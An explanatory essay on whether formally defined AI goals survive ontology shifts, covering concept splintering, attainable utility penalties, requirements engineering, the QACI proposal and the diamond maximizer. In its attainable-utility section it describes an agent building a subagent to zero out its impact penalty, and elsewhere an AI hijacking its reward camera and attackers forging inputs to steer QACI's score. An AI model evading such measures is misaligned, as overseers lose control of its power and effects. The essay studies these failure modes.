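# Formally Defined Concepts and Ontology Shift: Does Mathematical Precision Keep a Goal's Meaning Fixed in the World?

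## What splintering is, and what a formal definition fixes

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. Any statement of a goal takes its terms from a world model, which is the set of things and features that an agent or designer uses to describe the world. An ontology shift replaces one world model with another that has different basic things or features, as when relativity replaced Newtonian mechanics, or an account of moving atoms replaced laws about the pressure and volume of a gas. A goal written in the old terms may then have no clear meaning in the new ones. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in a 2011 paper.

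Ordinary words can splinter. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagines a machine from Homer's day with instructions to increase people's honour. Honour seemed a single definite thing to the people who lived by it. It has since split into reputation, chastity, personal integrity, a right to precedence and much else, and the instructions give the machine no way to choose among them.

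Mathematical terms seem more stable. A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide, and no discovery in physics will change which numbers are prime. Some alignment researchers hold that a goal written wholly in mathematics is therefore safe from ontology shift. If they are right, a goal written down precisely once will keep its meaning even for a machine that models the world with physics nobody has thought of yet, which would remove a central difficulty of alignment. If they are wrong, people who rely on such a goal can be sure only of what its symbols mean within mathematics, not of how they apply to the world.

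### How a concept splinters

A concept splinters when features that went together in the old world model no longer do in the new one, leaving several reasonable ways to apply the concept. Not every ontology shift causes this. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Filan (2022) asked whether one could have carried the concepts of Newtonian physics into relativity in many different ways. Armstrong said not really, and that sometimes an old concept has only one successor. Energy is roughly like that, but temperature isn't. The everyday idea behind remarks like "it feels hot today" led both to the physicist's temperature, which is the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and to the sensation of heat that a neuroscientist studies, which is a different thing.

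Armstrong's formal version starts by defining a model as a triple, M = (F, E, Q). F is the set of features. E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model should hold. Q is a probability distribution over E, which lets a user infer some features from others. For an ideal gas, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, E covers the ordinary conditions in which the ideal gas law works, and Q encodes that law.

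A new model M* = (F*, E*, Q*) refines the old one if it covers every environment the old one covered and does at least as well there, judged by some mix of accuracy and simplicity. A map q takes some or all of the new model's environments to the old environments they correspond to. For example, the van der Waals equation adds a feature to the ideal gas law, the volume that one mole of the molecules occupies, and q drops it. If a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen are at the same temperature and pressure, q maps both to "a litre of gas".

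Now give the old model a reward function R, a rule that assigns a score to each environment. A refactoring of R is a reward R* on the new model that agrees with R wherever anyone can compare them:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*))

for every new environment e* that q takes back to an old one. The equation puts no constraint at all on environments that have no old counterpart, and this is where the trouble comes in.

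A small example, with a setting simplified from one of Armstrong's, shows this. A workshop contains 100 red cubes and 100 blue eggs. The designer's model has a single feature, colour, and the reward is the number of red things, which is 100. A better model adds shape. "Count red" and "count cubes" both give 100 in this workshop, so both are refactorings of the original reward, as is any weighted average of the two. If someone brings in a blue cube, "count red" still gives 100 but "count cubes" gives 101.

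| Reward on the new model | Workshop as it was | One blue cube added | 1,000 blue cubes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count red | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Count cubes | 100 | 101 | 1,100 |
| Half of each | 100 | 100.5 | 600 |

"Count red" and "count cubes" are both simple and both fit everything in the old workshop, but they now give different counts. In Armstrong's terms, the refinement has splintered the reward. The difference here is only one in 101, but a machine that can make objects and is rewarded for cubes will make them in whatever colour is easiest to produce, so the last column shows what to expect from it.

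The reward was originally written as "count red", but in Armstrong's formalism, whether it should stay that way depends on the order in which the designer extends the model. Suppose the designer first adds the extra object to the colour-only model. The object is one more blue thing, so the reward stays at 100. If the designer then adds shape, "count red" is the only natural refactoring left. Going directly from the original workshop to the world with the blue cube and both features leaves two natural refactorings, one based on colour and one on shape. Armstrong recommends this direct comparison when a reward comes from a training environment, because the reward might have been about either feature. Writing a formal definition amounts to taking the first route. Once the designer has written "red", the definition excludes every future blue cube from the count, whether or not the designer's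 goal was about colour.

This account depends heavily on the word "natural". The reward "count red things, plus that one blue cube by the door" also fits the old workshop perfectly, and if it counted as a rival, any new object would splinter any reward. So Armstrong admits only refactorings that are simple to define from the new features, and he tolerates small disagreements between them. He doesn't specify how simple or how small, and he says the definition is full of caveats. Extra detail doesn't always cause splintering. If the new model distinguishes red from reddish purple, and every cube is one or the other while every egg is some shade of blue, the candidates still agree.

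Armstrong puts all such changes on one continuum, from a car in a new colour to a change in basic physics. Little needs to change at the mild end. If a classifier is trained only on black cats and white dogs, its labels fail on a white cat, even though the features are the same pixels as before and no better world model has replaced the old one.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when a concept is sure to have a single successor after an ontology shift. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable quantities, X1 and X2, but explain them by different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for the whole connection between X1 and X2, so that the two are independent given its value. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses, exactly when X1 alone determines the value of Alice's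 variable and X2 alone does too. One half of the proof is short. Bob could use X1 itself as his hidden variable, or X2, so Alice's must be recoverable from either one alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium qualifies, because any large chunk of the gas is enough to determine it and, given the temperature, the details of one chunk carry no information about a distant one.

This result shows when meaning carries over, and it holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. Suppose we pick an object at random from the workshop, and let X1 be its colour and X2 its shape. At first, shape reveals colour perfectly, so colour is a concept of the safe kind. After the first blue cube arrives, someone who knows the shape has an average uncertainty about colour of about 0.04 bits, which is small enough to ignore (a fair coin toss is 1 bit). After 1,000 blue cubes, it is 0.40 bits. The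 approximation was an average over the objects that existed at the time, but a machine that optimises for one feature makes exactly the objects that have that feature without the other. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that Alice and Bob agree in their predictions about X1 and X2, but a better world model often corrects some of the old predictions.

Armstrong himself told Filan that his formalism may be too general, since one can easily build toy cases where a concept can be extended and others where it can't, and that "universality properties in maths are cheap and easy". He thinks finding out how well human values extend to strange situations is mostly a matter for experiment.

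### A formal measure that stops tracking power

Armstrong and his collaborator Rebecca Gorman also discuss attainable utility, a concept that had a formal definition from the start. This example addresses the possible objection that the workshop proves nothing about mathematical goals because "red" is an everyday word. The concept comes from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) and is meant to keep an agent from causing large side effects, or from gathering power, when the designer may have got the reward wrong.

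The agent has a main reward and a list of auxiliary rewards R1, …, RN. For each of these, let ui(s, a) be the attainable utility: the highest discounted total of Ri that the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and pursued nothing but Ri from then on. Let a0 be a baseline action, such as doing nothing. The impact of an action, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates the method, is the distance between the two lists of attainable utilities:

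impact(s, a) = |u1(s, a) − u1(s, a0)| + … + |uN(s, a) − uN(s, a0)|

The designer divides the impact by a scale (such as the total of the baseline utilities, if rewards are positive), multiplies it by a constant λ, and subtracts the result from the main reward. Suppose two auxiliary rewards have attainable utilities of 10 and 6 under the baseline, and an action would change them to 4 and 9. The action's impact is 6 + 3 = 9, or about 0.56 after division by 16. The penalty counts gains and losses equally, so the agent is also penalized for making itself more capable.

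Every symbol in that definition has an exact meaning. The method also works surprisingly well in small simulated worlds. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports cautious and effective behaviour even with randomly generated auxiliary rewards, which carry no information about what the designer wanted.

Armstrong and Gorman grant that in typical situations, measuring an agent's attainable utility gives a fair idea of its power. They argue that this breaks down in general situations, where an agent can hold its attainable utility steady without any real limit on its power or side effects. For example, Armstrong has pointed out that the agent can build a subagent whose job is to keep the agent's measured utilities at their baseline levels whatever the agent does next. The penalty is then close to zero, even though the agent has added a new and possibly very capable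 machine to the world, which acts as the agent designed it to.

Alexander Turner, who developed the measure, proposes using the agent's main reward as the auxiliary one. The agent then can't become better able to pursue its main reward while the measure stays flat, because the measure is its ability to pursue that reward. Nor can it score well on the penalised reward undetected, since subtracting a penalty never increases a reward. Perhaps this closes the loophole. Armstrong had noticed an agent gaining power, in the ordinary sense, while the number stayed the same, though nobody found a mistake in the original formula. Turner's answer is a different formula that he expects to track power more closely.

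Armstrong and Gorman describe the failure as the concepts of power and of side effects splintering between typical and general situations. In a footnote, they offer a description they regard as equivalent, in which the concepts stay the same and only the correlation between preserving attainable utility and restricting power breaks. They accept either description because they think most descriptive labels stand for bundles of correlated features, and such a label fails when the correlations break.

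The choice between those descriptions matters more for a question about formal definitions than the footnote suggests, because each goes with a different reading of the question. On the narrow reading, the question is whether a formal term keeps its formal meaning through an ontology shift. It does, almost trivially. For example, attainable utility is the same function of states and actions before and after the subagent appears. On the wide reading, the question is whether the term still matches the thing in the world that people introduced it to describe. If people use the formal term correctly and it still doesn't match that thing, that is a grounding failure, and no property of the formula rules one out.

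The two descriptions also call for different repairs. If the concept of power has splintered, somebody has to decide what will now count as power, and there may be no fact that makes the decision right. If only the correlation has broken, the concept is as clear as before, but the measure is a poor proxy for it and we need a better measure. The subagent case looks like a broken correlation, because hardly anyone who hears it feels torn about whether the agent has gained power.

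### Definitions and designations

Software engineers encountered the same gap in the 1990s, without alignment in mind. Michael Jackson, a consultant in London, and Pamela Zave, of AT&T Bell Laboratories, were working on formal methods for stating what software should do. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood some very basic issues. To address one of these issues, they distinguished two ways of giving a term its meaning.

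Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, illustrate it with the control software for a turnstile at a zoo. The turnstile has a coin slot and a rotating barrier. A visitor pushes the barrier to a halfway position, from which it carries on turning by itself and nudges the visitor in. Before writing any formulas, Jackson and Zave list the kinds of event that matter, each with a term and an informal rule for recognising it:

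- Push: a visitor moves the barrier to the halfway position.
- Enter: a visitor pushes the barrier all the way and so gets into the zoo.
- Coin: someone puts a valid coin in the slot.
- Lock: the turnstile receives a signal to lock.
- Unlock: the turnstile receives a signal to unlock.

These are designations, informal rules that link basic formal terms to the things in the world they stand for. A formal definition fixes a term wholly by other terms in a formal language, so no observation can make the definition false. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a student glossary based on a later paper by Zave and Jackson, adds that the terms inside a definition must themselves have definitions or designations. Any chain of definitions about the world therefore ends in a rule written in ordinary language.

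Jackson and Zave define three states of the turnstile by the history of its signals. The turnstile starts in state LU0. An Unlock signal takes it to LU1, and a Lock signal takes it back. Any signal out of turn, such as the second Lock in the sequence Unlock, Lock, Lock, takes it to LU2, where it stays. Every possible sequence of signals leads to one of these states, so no observation could conflict with the definition.

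The claim that no Push occurs in state LU0 uses the same terms as the definition, but observation could refute it. A visitor would only have to push the barrier before the first Unlock signal and find that it moves. Similarly, two pushes with no entry between them would refute the claim that Push and Enter events alternate. The definition of LU0 records only which signals the turnstile has received, not whether it is locked. If the bolt has snapped, the turnstile is still in LU0 by definition, even though anyone can walk in. Because the definition refers only to signals, nothing the barrier does can refute it, but it also can't guarantee that the bolt holds.

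Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, makes the same point with a warehouse. He defines the expected stock of widgets as the sum of all recorded movements in and out. The actual stock, the number of widgets in the warehouse at a given time, needs its own designation. If 500 widgets have come in and 180 have gone out, the expected stock is 320, even if a count finds 312 on the shelves. The count refutes only the further assertion that the two numbers are always equal, meaning that no widgets are stolen or evaporate.

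Designations are the weak point because, as Jackson writes, the natural world is informal, so the recognition rule is bound to be imperfect. His example is "mother". The rule "x is the mother of y" leaves adoptive mothers and stepmothers in doubt, so he tightens it to "x is the genetic mother of y". Even this may fail, he notes, if genetic engineering can one day combine the inheritance of several mothers in one child. This is splintering, described some two decades before Armstrong's work on it, and it affects a term that precise definitions can depend on. The formal definition of a maternal grandmother as the mother of one's mother would stay the same, but nobody could say how many maternal grandmothers such a child has.

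Jackson advises choosing terms with the most reliable recognition rules available and defining everything else from them. "Flight" is a bad choice for an airline system because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether one flight can continue on two planes. He designates planes, take-offs and landings instead, and defines a "trip" as a take-off together with the next landing of the same plane. Jackson asks only that a rule cope with the present world and with whatever changes come before the system goes out of use, so "b is a bird" may serve for a children's zoo but be useless for a study of evolution. This standard is sensible for an airline, but it is much harder to meet for an AI system that may itself transform the world in which its goal has to apply, because the designer can't say what the world will be like during the system's working life.

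Missing designations have caused trouble in practice. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The requirement was simple to write formally: the indicator shows "shut" if and only if the valve is shut. But the indicator actually showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Jackson thinks an explicit statement of what "valve shut" stood for would have helped prevent the mistake.

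### What a proof covers

Jackson and Zave then ask how software can bring about anything in the world at all, and this needs three kinds of statement. A requirement is a condition that people want to hold in the world. A specification is a condition on a machine's behaviour, stated in terms the machine can sense or control. A domain assumption is a claim about how the world behaves whatever the machine does. The pattern that links them is

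domain assumptions, specification ⊢ requirement

where the symbol ⊢ means "entail": from the statements on the left one can deduce the one on the right, with no further knowledge of the world.

The zoo wants entries never to exceed payments, but the machine has no sensor for Enter events. It receives only Push and Coin signals and sends only Lock and Unlock signals. Jackson and Zave therefore work backward from the requirement to something the machine can do.

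1. Push and Enter events alternate, starting with a Push. This is a domain assumption, and it follows that entries never exceed pushes.
2. It is then enough to stop pushes from exceeding coins. This is stricter than what the zoo asked for, but once a visitor has pushed without paying, nothing can keep the barrier from carrying them in.
3. No Push occurs in state LU0. This is a domain assumption as well, and it means that the machine can prevent pushes by sending a Lock signal.
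4. Hydraulic damping puts at least 750 milliseconds between a Push and the Enter that follows, and at least 10 between that Enter and the next Push. So the machine has 760 milliseconds in which to lock the turnstile after a Push has used up the last coin.

The zoo also wants people who have paid to be able to get in, so a further rule requires the machine to unlock a locked turnstile within 250 milliseconds if there is a coin in credit. The specification consists of these timing rules and conditions on when the machine must not lock or unlock the turnstile. It doesn't mention entering the zoo. Jackson and Zave concede that their derivation is too informal to count as a proof and skips some subtleties about Push and Enter, even though the example has only five kinds of event.

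Formal verification is a proof, usually checked by a computer, that a system meets its specification under stated assumptions. The proof also relies on a trusted base, which is everything assumed to work correctly: the proof checker, the compiler, the runtime (the software that supports a program while it runs) and the hardware. The trusted base can be wrong, but formal statements about this sort of thing tend to be reliable. As Jackson puts it, engineers have built computers with care so that, for practical purposes, the description in the programming manual holds. No one has engineered the behavior of zoo visitors to match a formal description in this way.

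Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, identifies which checks can be done by proof. One is that the program, running on a particular computer, satisfies its specification. Another is that the specification, given the domain assumptions, satisfies the requirement. Both are objective if people write everything down precisely enough, and a computer could in principle do both, though Easterbrook notes that the second is usually done by hand, if at all. He calls two other checks subjective by nature: whether the designers found all the relevant requirements, and whether they found and understood all the relevant domain assumptions. His example is a door that opens with a password. The software may satisfy its specification and, in an office, keep unauthorised people out. If the same software is used in a care home where residents can't remember their passwords and share them, it no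 longer keeps unauthorised people out, even though a proof that it satisfies its specification would still be valid.

The same holds at the zoo. Suppose the damper wears out and pushes start to come 500 milliseconds apart. A domain assumption is now false, so the entailment is still valid but no longer shows that the requirement holds, and a visitor may get in free before the lock engages. An engineer could discover this by timing the pushes. Now suppose a visitor climbs over the barrier. The designation defines an Enter event as somebody pushing the barrier all the way, so the climb doesn't count as an entry. Entries still don't exceed payments and every domain assumption is still true, even though the visitor is in the zoo without having paid.

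## A goal written entirely in mathematics: the QACI proposal

Every formal term in the zoo example rested on informal designations. In 2023 Orthogonal, a non-profit alignment group based in Europe, proposed a goal for a superintelligent AI that was meant to need no such designations. Tamsin Leake, the group's founder, wanted the whole goal to be one mathematical expression, including the part that picks out our world and a person in it whose judgement the AI should follow. The proposal is called QACI (pronounced "quashy"), which stands for question-answer counterfactual interval. The interval is a period of about a week in which somebody answers a question, and it is counterfactual because nobody really asked the question.

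The general approach, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, is older than QACI. *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of listing them. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gave a mathematical version, in which the AI tries to control a number that a hypothetical human with a computer would eventually produce. He thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he also said it did not adequately solve the problem of controlling AI.

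### The argument for a formal goal

Leake's argument has six steps.

1. An AI powerful enough to decide the future will pursue a coherent goal, and it will go on improving itself after it is out of its makers' hands.
2. Its ontologies will "break and reshape" as it learns.
3. A goal that points to a concept inside the AI's world model may then stop meaning anything definite. It works up to a certain point in the AI's development, when what we need is a goal that works from a certain point onwards.
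4. The value of a mathematical expression doesn't depend on anybody's world model.
5. An AI that maximises such an expression therefore keeps the same goal however its physics changes, and learning only improves its guesses about the expression's value.
6. Some expression exists that would lead a mathematical oracle with unlimited computing power to act as we would want, if the oracle had it as a goal.

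One reader objected that the meaning of mathematical concepts can shift too, since mathematicians and philosophers still argue about the foundations of mathematics. This seems a weak objection to QACI, which uses only countable sets and programs that halt. Most people who doubt that every question about infinite sets has an answer still accept that a given program either halts or doesn't.

The claim that a suitable expression exists is much more open to doubt, because "as we would want" is about the world. Leake calls this a factual property that the goal ought to have, and writing the goal in symbols doesn't give it that property. QACI is the attempt to find such an expression. How to build an AI that pursues a given expression is a separate problem. Leake prefers that people not discuss it in public, because a solution would also help anyone building a dangerous AI.

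### From a random file to a score

The physical part of QACI is simple. Before anyone launches the AI, the user's computer generates a large random file, and the user reads it. The file will be noise, but if it had contained a readable question, the user would have spent about a week answering it and saved the answer as a second file. QACI's mathematics describes what that second file would have contained if the first had contained a particular question. Most of the construction serves to pick out this week of history without using words like "file", "user" or "Earth".

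Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* gives the mathematics in full. In slightly simplified notation, α is the starting state of a possible universe, and ω is a world-state, the complete state of a universe at one moment. The formula covers every α that a computer could run and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Within a universe, a state that takes n steps of computation to reach gets a weight of roughly 1/n². Leake and Persson sketch this on a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealised machine that can carry out any quantum algorithm. At least one α should therefore reproduce our physics, and nobody has to know which one.

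A blob is a string of bits stored somewhere in a world-state. To locate a blob b in a world-state ω, the formula ranges over every pair of programs f and g that can take ω apart and reassemble it. Program f splits ω into b and τ, which is everything in the world except b. Program g combines τ with any blob b′ of the same length as b to build a world-state, γ(b′). Program g must rebuild the original world from the original blob, so γ(b) = ω, and f must recover b′ from γ(b′).

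Suppose a whole world consists of eight cells, 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1, and the blob is 101. At least two programs find it:

| Cells that f reads | Blob found | World-state after replacing the blob with 000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 and 5 | 101 | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 2, 4 and 5 | 101 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 1 |

Both locations pass every test and imply the same things about the actual world, but they imply different things about what the world would have been like with a different blob in it. Similarly, "count red" and "count cubes" gave the same count in the old workshop until the blue cube arrived.

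QACI deals with rival locations by weighting them:

weight(f, g) = D(ω) × K(f, g | ξ) × average over b′ of [S(ω, γ(b′)) / T(b′)]

D(ω) is the weight of the world-state. K(f, g | ξ) is larger when the two programs are simpler, given some background information ξ. This information might describe how to read the memory of a particular laptop, so that several files on the laptop can share one description. S measures how much history two world-states have in common, and T is the time the programs take to run. For each pair of programs, only the world-states closest in time count.

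Now let b be the random file, q. If q′ is a question of the same length, γ(q′) is a world in which the user opened the file and found that question in it. The same locating function then searches the futures of γ(q′) for an answer r. The user attaches to r a signature, which is a long code that takes a lot of computation to produce, so that stray strings are unlikely to be mistaken for answers. The result is A(q′), a weighted list of possible answers.

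The opening question is a sentence such as "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros. A valid answer must be a mathematical expression for a function that scores each possible action. The expression may contain A itself, so a user who needs more than a week can return one that passes notes to another week, or to a large network of weeks in which the user checks work from other weeks.

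The score of an action a is then

score(a) = Σ w(h) × u(h, a)

where the sum runs over hypotheses h. Each hypothesis is a choice of α, ξ and a location for q. Its weight is w(h), and u(h, a) is the average score that the answers found under h give to a. Two more blobs, μ1 and μ2, narrow the hypotheses down. One dates from before q and the other from after q but before the AI's launch, and they might contain a copy of Wikipedia or the AI's own code. A hypothesis counts only if q comes after μ1 and before μ2. The AI picks the action with the best score it can find, outputs it and halts. The action could be a Linux command, and Leake expects it to build and launch a better AI.

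### Why point to a file

Orthogonal's researchers think this is easier than specifying a diamond maximizer, an AI whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. That requires defining diamond in terms of physics, in a way that still works if the physics is revised. A file is only a pattern, which might be stored on a disk as magnetised regions or as trapped charge. The designer doesn't have to say which, because the formula considers every program that could read it off. If physicists replaced the theory of electrons, q would still be the same string of bits.

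The test for having found the file is also exact, with none of the borderline cases that troubled Jackson with "mother" or "flight". A gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so the chance that a given gigabyte of random data matches q is 1 in 2^8,000,000,000, and that denominator has about 2.4 billion digits.

Leake took the idea of pointing to a user from PreDCA, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy in which the AI searches the universe for the agent that launched it and works out what that agent wants. QACI looks for strings instead of agents because information theory gives some guarantees about strings.

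This is an advantage over Jackson's designations, because QACI's formula contains every digit of q. But the formula specifies the string this exactly, not the user whose answer QACI needs. QACI gets from the string to the user through the weights on universes, the weights on locations and the order of events.

### Where the world comes back in

The weights on universes are partly a free choice. In a fictional dialogue Leake wrote to explain the plan, one character asks why the weight falls with the square of the number of steps and not with some other power. Another replies that other powers would work, but one has to pick something, and this one is simple. The choice can change which string gets the most weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the real file lies a billion steps into its universe, and a rival string lies a million steps into another universe that takes 25 more bits to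 describe. With 1/n², the rival has about 3% of the real file's weight. With 1/n³, it has about 30 times the real file's weight. Both formulas are mathematically valid, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer the one that finds our world.

A larger assumption is that our universe is on the list. Physics may use real numbers with infinitely many digits, but Leake answers that a computer can run one step at one binary digit of precision, then two steps at two digits, and so on. For any finite stretch of history, the simulation eventually becomes indistinguishable from the real thing. This covers continuous physics, but not laws that no computer can approximate. A character in the dialogue asks whether the mathematics could be fixed if this view of reality turned out to be wrong, and is told that it depends on how it was wrong. The character is asking about an ontology shift. Leake can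 rewrite the formula before launch, but afterwards the AI has every reason to keep the original, whose value would then be an average over universes that don't include ours.

The locating function can fail even if our universe has nearly all the weight. When the user opens the random file, copies of it exist on the disk, in the computer's memory and, in some form, on the screen. A pair of programs might replace only the copy on the disk while the user is already reading the one on the screen. That pair passes all the tests, but the user in γ(q′) sees noise and never answers. Leake concedes that the basic conditions leave f and g a lot of freedom, perhaps too much.

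*QACI the problem of blob location* also considers where the file's randomness comes from. If it comes from a quantum process, putting in a different question might just mean finding the branch of the universe where the bits came out differently. If the file comes from a deterministic program, there is no such branch, and getting a different file requires changing the past or breaking the laws of physics at the moment of writing. Which counterfactual is right seems to depend on physics, in particular on whether the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true.

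Leake and Persson rescale the weights of the answers under each location of the question so that they add up to 1, because a location shouldn't count for less when its answer took a lot of work and is hard to find. But the rescaling also makes bad locations more troublesome. A location where the user never saw the question still gets its full weight if any stray string there passes for an answer, and some string nearly always will, since a contrived enough f can extract almost anything from a long stretch of memory.

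Leake hopes that errors like this average out as noise. That's plausible for errors with no common direction, but some errors might push the same way. Other AIs, or aliens in distant parts of the universe, could fill their surroundings with fake questions and answers to control the score. Suppose the correct locations give a good action 0.9 and a harmful one 0.2, while the locations an attacker controls give them 0 and 1. The harmful action wins once the attacker's locations have more than about 41% of the weight, so the attacker doesn't need a majority. Counting only the closest matches in time is meant to exclude later AIs, and Leake suggests combining the scores by a bargaining rule that resists threats. Leake also asks for someone who knows more physics to check whether alien superintelligences could forge any blob that people might use.

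Finally, even if the formula finds the right file and the right week, no symbol in it stands for the user. If another laboratory launches a hostile AI during that week and it takes over the user's computer, the signed file that AI writes counts as the answer. Leake lists protecting the week against this as an open problem. The signatures also depend on a claim about machines, that signatures are easy for the user to compute and too hard for the AI. To achieve this, Leake and Persson suggest using a quantum computation and running the AI on classical hardware. If the AI gets access to a quantum computer or finds a shortcut, the claim becomes false without any change to the formula. The proposal also depends on a second claim about machines, that the AI can affect the world only through its output. Leake needs this because the AI's goal is to solve a mathematical problem, which gives it no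 reason to care what happens to the world along the way.

In Jackson and Zave's terms, QACI makes the designation itself formal, then needs domain assumptions to connect that designation to us. If those assumptions are false, the result is a grounding failure that the AI would have no reason to correct.

### Objections and replies

Many people first object that nobody could compute the expression, since it involves running whole universes. Leake replies that we often make good guesses about things we can't compute. If someone defined you as a pattern in a vast computation and asked whether you were more likely to be thinking about your father or about the Pope's uncle, you could answer without simulating the Big Bang. *The formal goal is a pointer*, a defence of the plan from April 2024, adds that a superintelligent AI will learn what people value anyway, so the goal only has to point to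 those values. This seems right, and it answers the objection. But it also warns that if the formula points to something else, the AI will recognise that people tried to point to their values and failed, and will maximise that other thing anyway.

A commenter raised a deeper objection, asking how QACI handles the fact that "what would have happened if" often has no definite answer. Leake replied that QACI's counterfactuals may be defined wrongly, but they are not under-defined. That is correct, but the difficulty is that the formula replaces a vague idea that people understand with a precise one that may not match it. The commenter proposed that the AI should stay uncertain about which way of handling counterfactuals is right and be guided by how people would want it to reason. Leake thought the plan needed only accuracy. It's hard to see how accuracy helps if the definition is wrong, since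 the AI will then be accurate about the wrong counterfactual.

Other readers worried about QACI's reliance on a human. Some saw it as a minor variation on HCH, an earlier idea in which a person answers questions with help from simulated copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Another concern was that over millions of repetitions, somebody will get hit by a truck or drop a coffee cup on the keyboard, and the AI may read the resulting gibberish as mathematics. Leake's remedy is to put slightly different versions of each question to a thousand copies and discard garbled replies, which should handle accidents. But Leake admitted that this probably wouldn't help against a hostile AI inside the simulated week, because the AI could take over all the copies.

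The user's answer might also not be a good one. In the discussion of the 2024 defence, a critic brought up Mao Zedong and the convicted crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. The defender was 60% confident that these two and nearly everyone else would arrive at much the same values if they were rational enough, and accepted that QACI has a huge problem if this is wrong. The critic did not trust even their own values for this role, because someone living in an ordinary society may want different things from the same person given control of the universe. If so, "what the user wants" has more than one meaning even within the week that QACI points to, however well the formula locates that week.

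One commenter in the same discussion offered a philosophical defence, noting that we can refer to things we can't define, as with "the contents of the box in front of me". But that description works because the speaker is next to the box. QACI's formula has to pick out the box from outside every possible universe, and whether structure alone can do that is an old question about reference.

The AI might also do irreversible damage before it has worked out what its goal is. Leake replies that the AI can guess early on that its user, whoever that is, would dislike such damage. One critic doubted that this would make the AI careful enough, while another reader feared that it would be so unsure of its goal that it would never act. Leake counts this among the plan's unsolved problems, along with locating blobs and building an AI that pursues a formal goal.

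### What became of the agenda

Leake called QACI the group's foremost agenda in its founding announcement, *Orthogonal*, and expected significant progress within months to years. *Appendices to the live agendas*, part of a 2023 survey of alignment research, listed HCH among seemingly dead ideas and referred readers to QACI. The group started an index of its QACI posts, *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*, which Leake promised to keep up to date. The 2024 defence said that QACI and formal alignment in general had lots of problems, which its author would probably write about later.

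It is unclear whether anyone is still working on QACI in 2026. QACI borrowed the idea of locating a user from Kosoy's research, which has funding until about the end of 2027, according to ALTER (2026), the organisation that pays her salary.

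## A goal defined by atoms: the diamond maximizer

The diamond maximizer, which Orthogonal's researchers hoped to avoid having to specify, is a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The task is to write a program that turns as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. In Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article for an online encyclopedia of alignment, Yudkowsky chooses this goal because diamond seems easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. This definition doesn't depend on what honour or happiness is, so if the program still goes wrong, the vagueness of human values isn't the cause.

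Yudkowsky also removes most of the practical obstacles. The agent has unlimited computing power, runs on a computer that nothing in the world can tamper with, and meets no other agents like itself. The remaining difficulty is ontology identification, which means getting a goal to refer to the right things even if the agent's description of the world changes in ways its programmers did not foresee.

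### From sense data to atoms

Yudkowsky starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could turn its actions into its future observations and rewards. It gives simpler programs more weight, discounts those that predict badly, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI receives the reward as an input, like a camera image, so nobody needs to know what the programs represent.

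AIXI's inputs don't include the amount of diamond in the world. The program that best predicts those inputs may well contain a detailed model of the world, but there is no general rule for finding carbon atoms in it. For example, the program might simulate a universe in which a civilisation predicts the inputs. The programmers would then have to decode that civilisation's thoughts to count diamonds, and this would work only if somebody in it had worked out how much diamond there was. Rewarding AIXI for camera pictures of diamonds doesn't help either, because AIXI could build a machine that takes over the camera and shows it such pictures.

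Yudkowsky therefore restricts the hypotheses. His next agent, AIXI-atomic, considers only universes made of indivisible atoms. LessWrong's *Ontology identification*, a tutorial on the same case, allows each universe up to 10^100 particles spread over up to 10^50 light-years. Every simulated atom has a number for its element, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bound to. The agent then works as follows:

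1. It gives each atomic universe a prior probability.
2. It works out what its camera would show in each universe, using a fixed rule that turns simulated light into camera data, and updates the probabilities on what the camera really shows.
3. For each possible action, it counts the type-6 atoms that would be bound to exactly four other type-6 atoms in each universe.
4. It averages these counts by probability and takes the action with the highest average.

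The thought experiment assumes that the programmers have patched their rules for atoms to fit every experiment they know of, even if the patches are ugly. It also assumes that the universe contains exactly one computer of this kind, so the agent knows where it is. The formal definition of diamond then depends only on designating type-6 objects as carbon atoms.

### When the evidence favours nuclear physics

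Suppose the programmers know only the physics of around 1900. After they switch the agent on, experiments show that atoms have nuclei and obey quantum mechanics. A person who wanted diamonds would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus of six protons with electrons around it, and would still want diamonds. AIXI-atomic can't conclude this, because none of its hypotheses contains a proton.

Because of its design, the agent instead shifts probability to the simplest atomic universe that still predicts the new results. Yudkowsky argues that this universe will probably contain an enormous computer, built of indivisible atoms, which simulates nuclear and quantum physics and sends the output to the agent's camera. The hypothesis seems silly to us, but it predicts the experiments in detail, and the agent has no simpler one that does.

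On this hypothesis, the diamonds that the camera shows are patterns in the computer's memory and contain no type-6 atoms. Only diamonds in the outer universe, where the computer is, count. So the agent picks actions it expects to increase the amount of diamond there. Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious what behaviour this would produce, but there is no reason to expect the agent to fill our universe with diamond.

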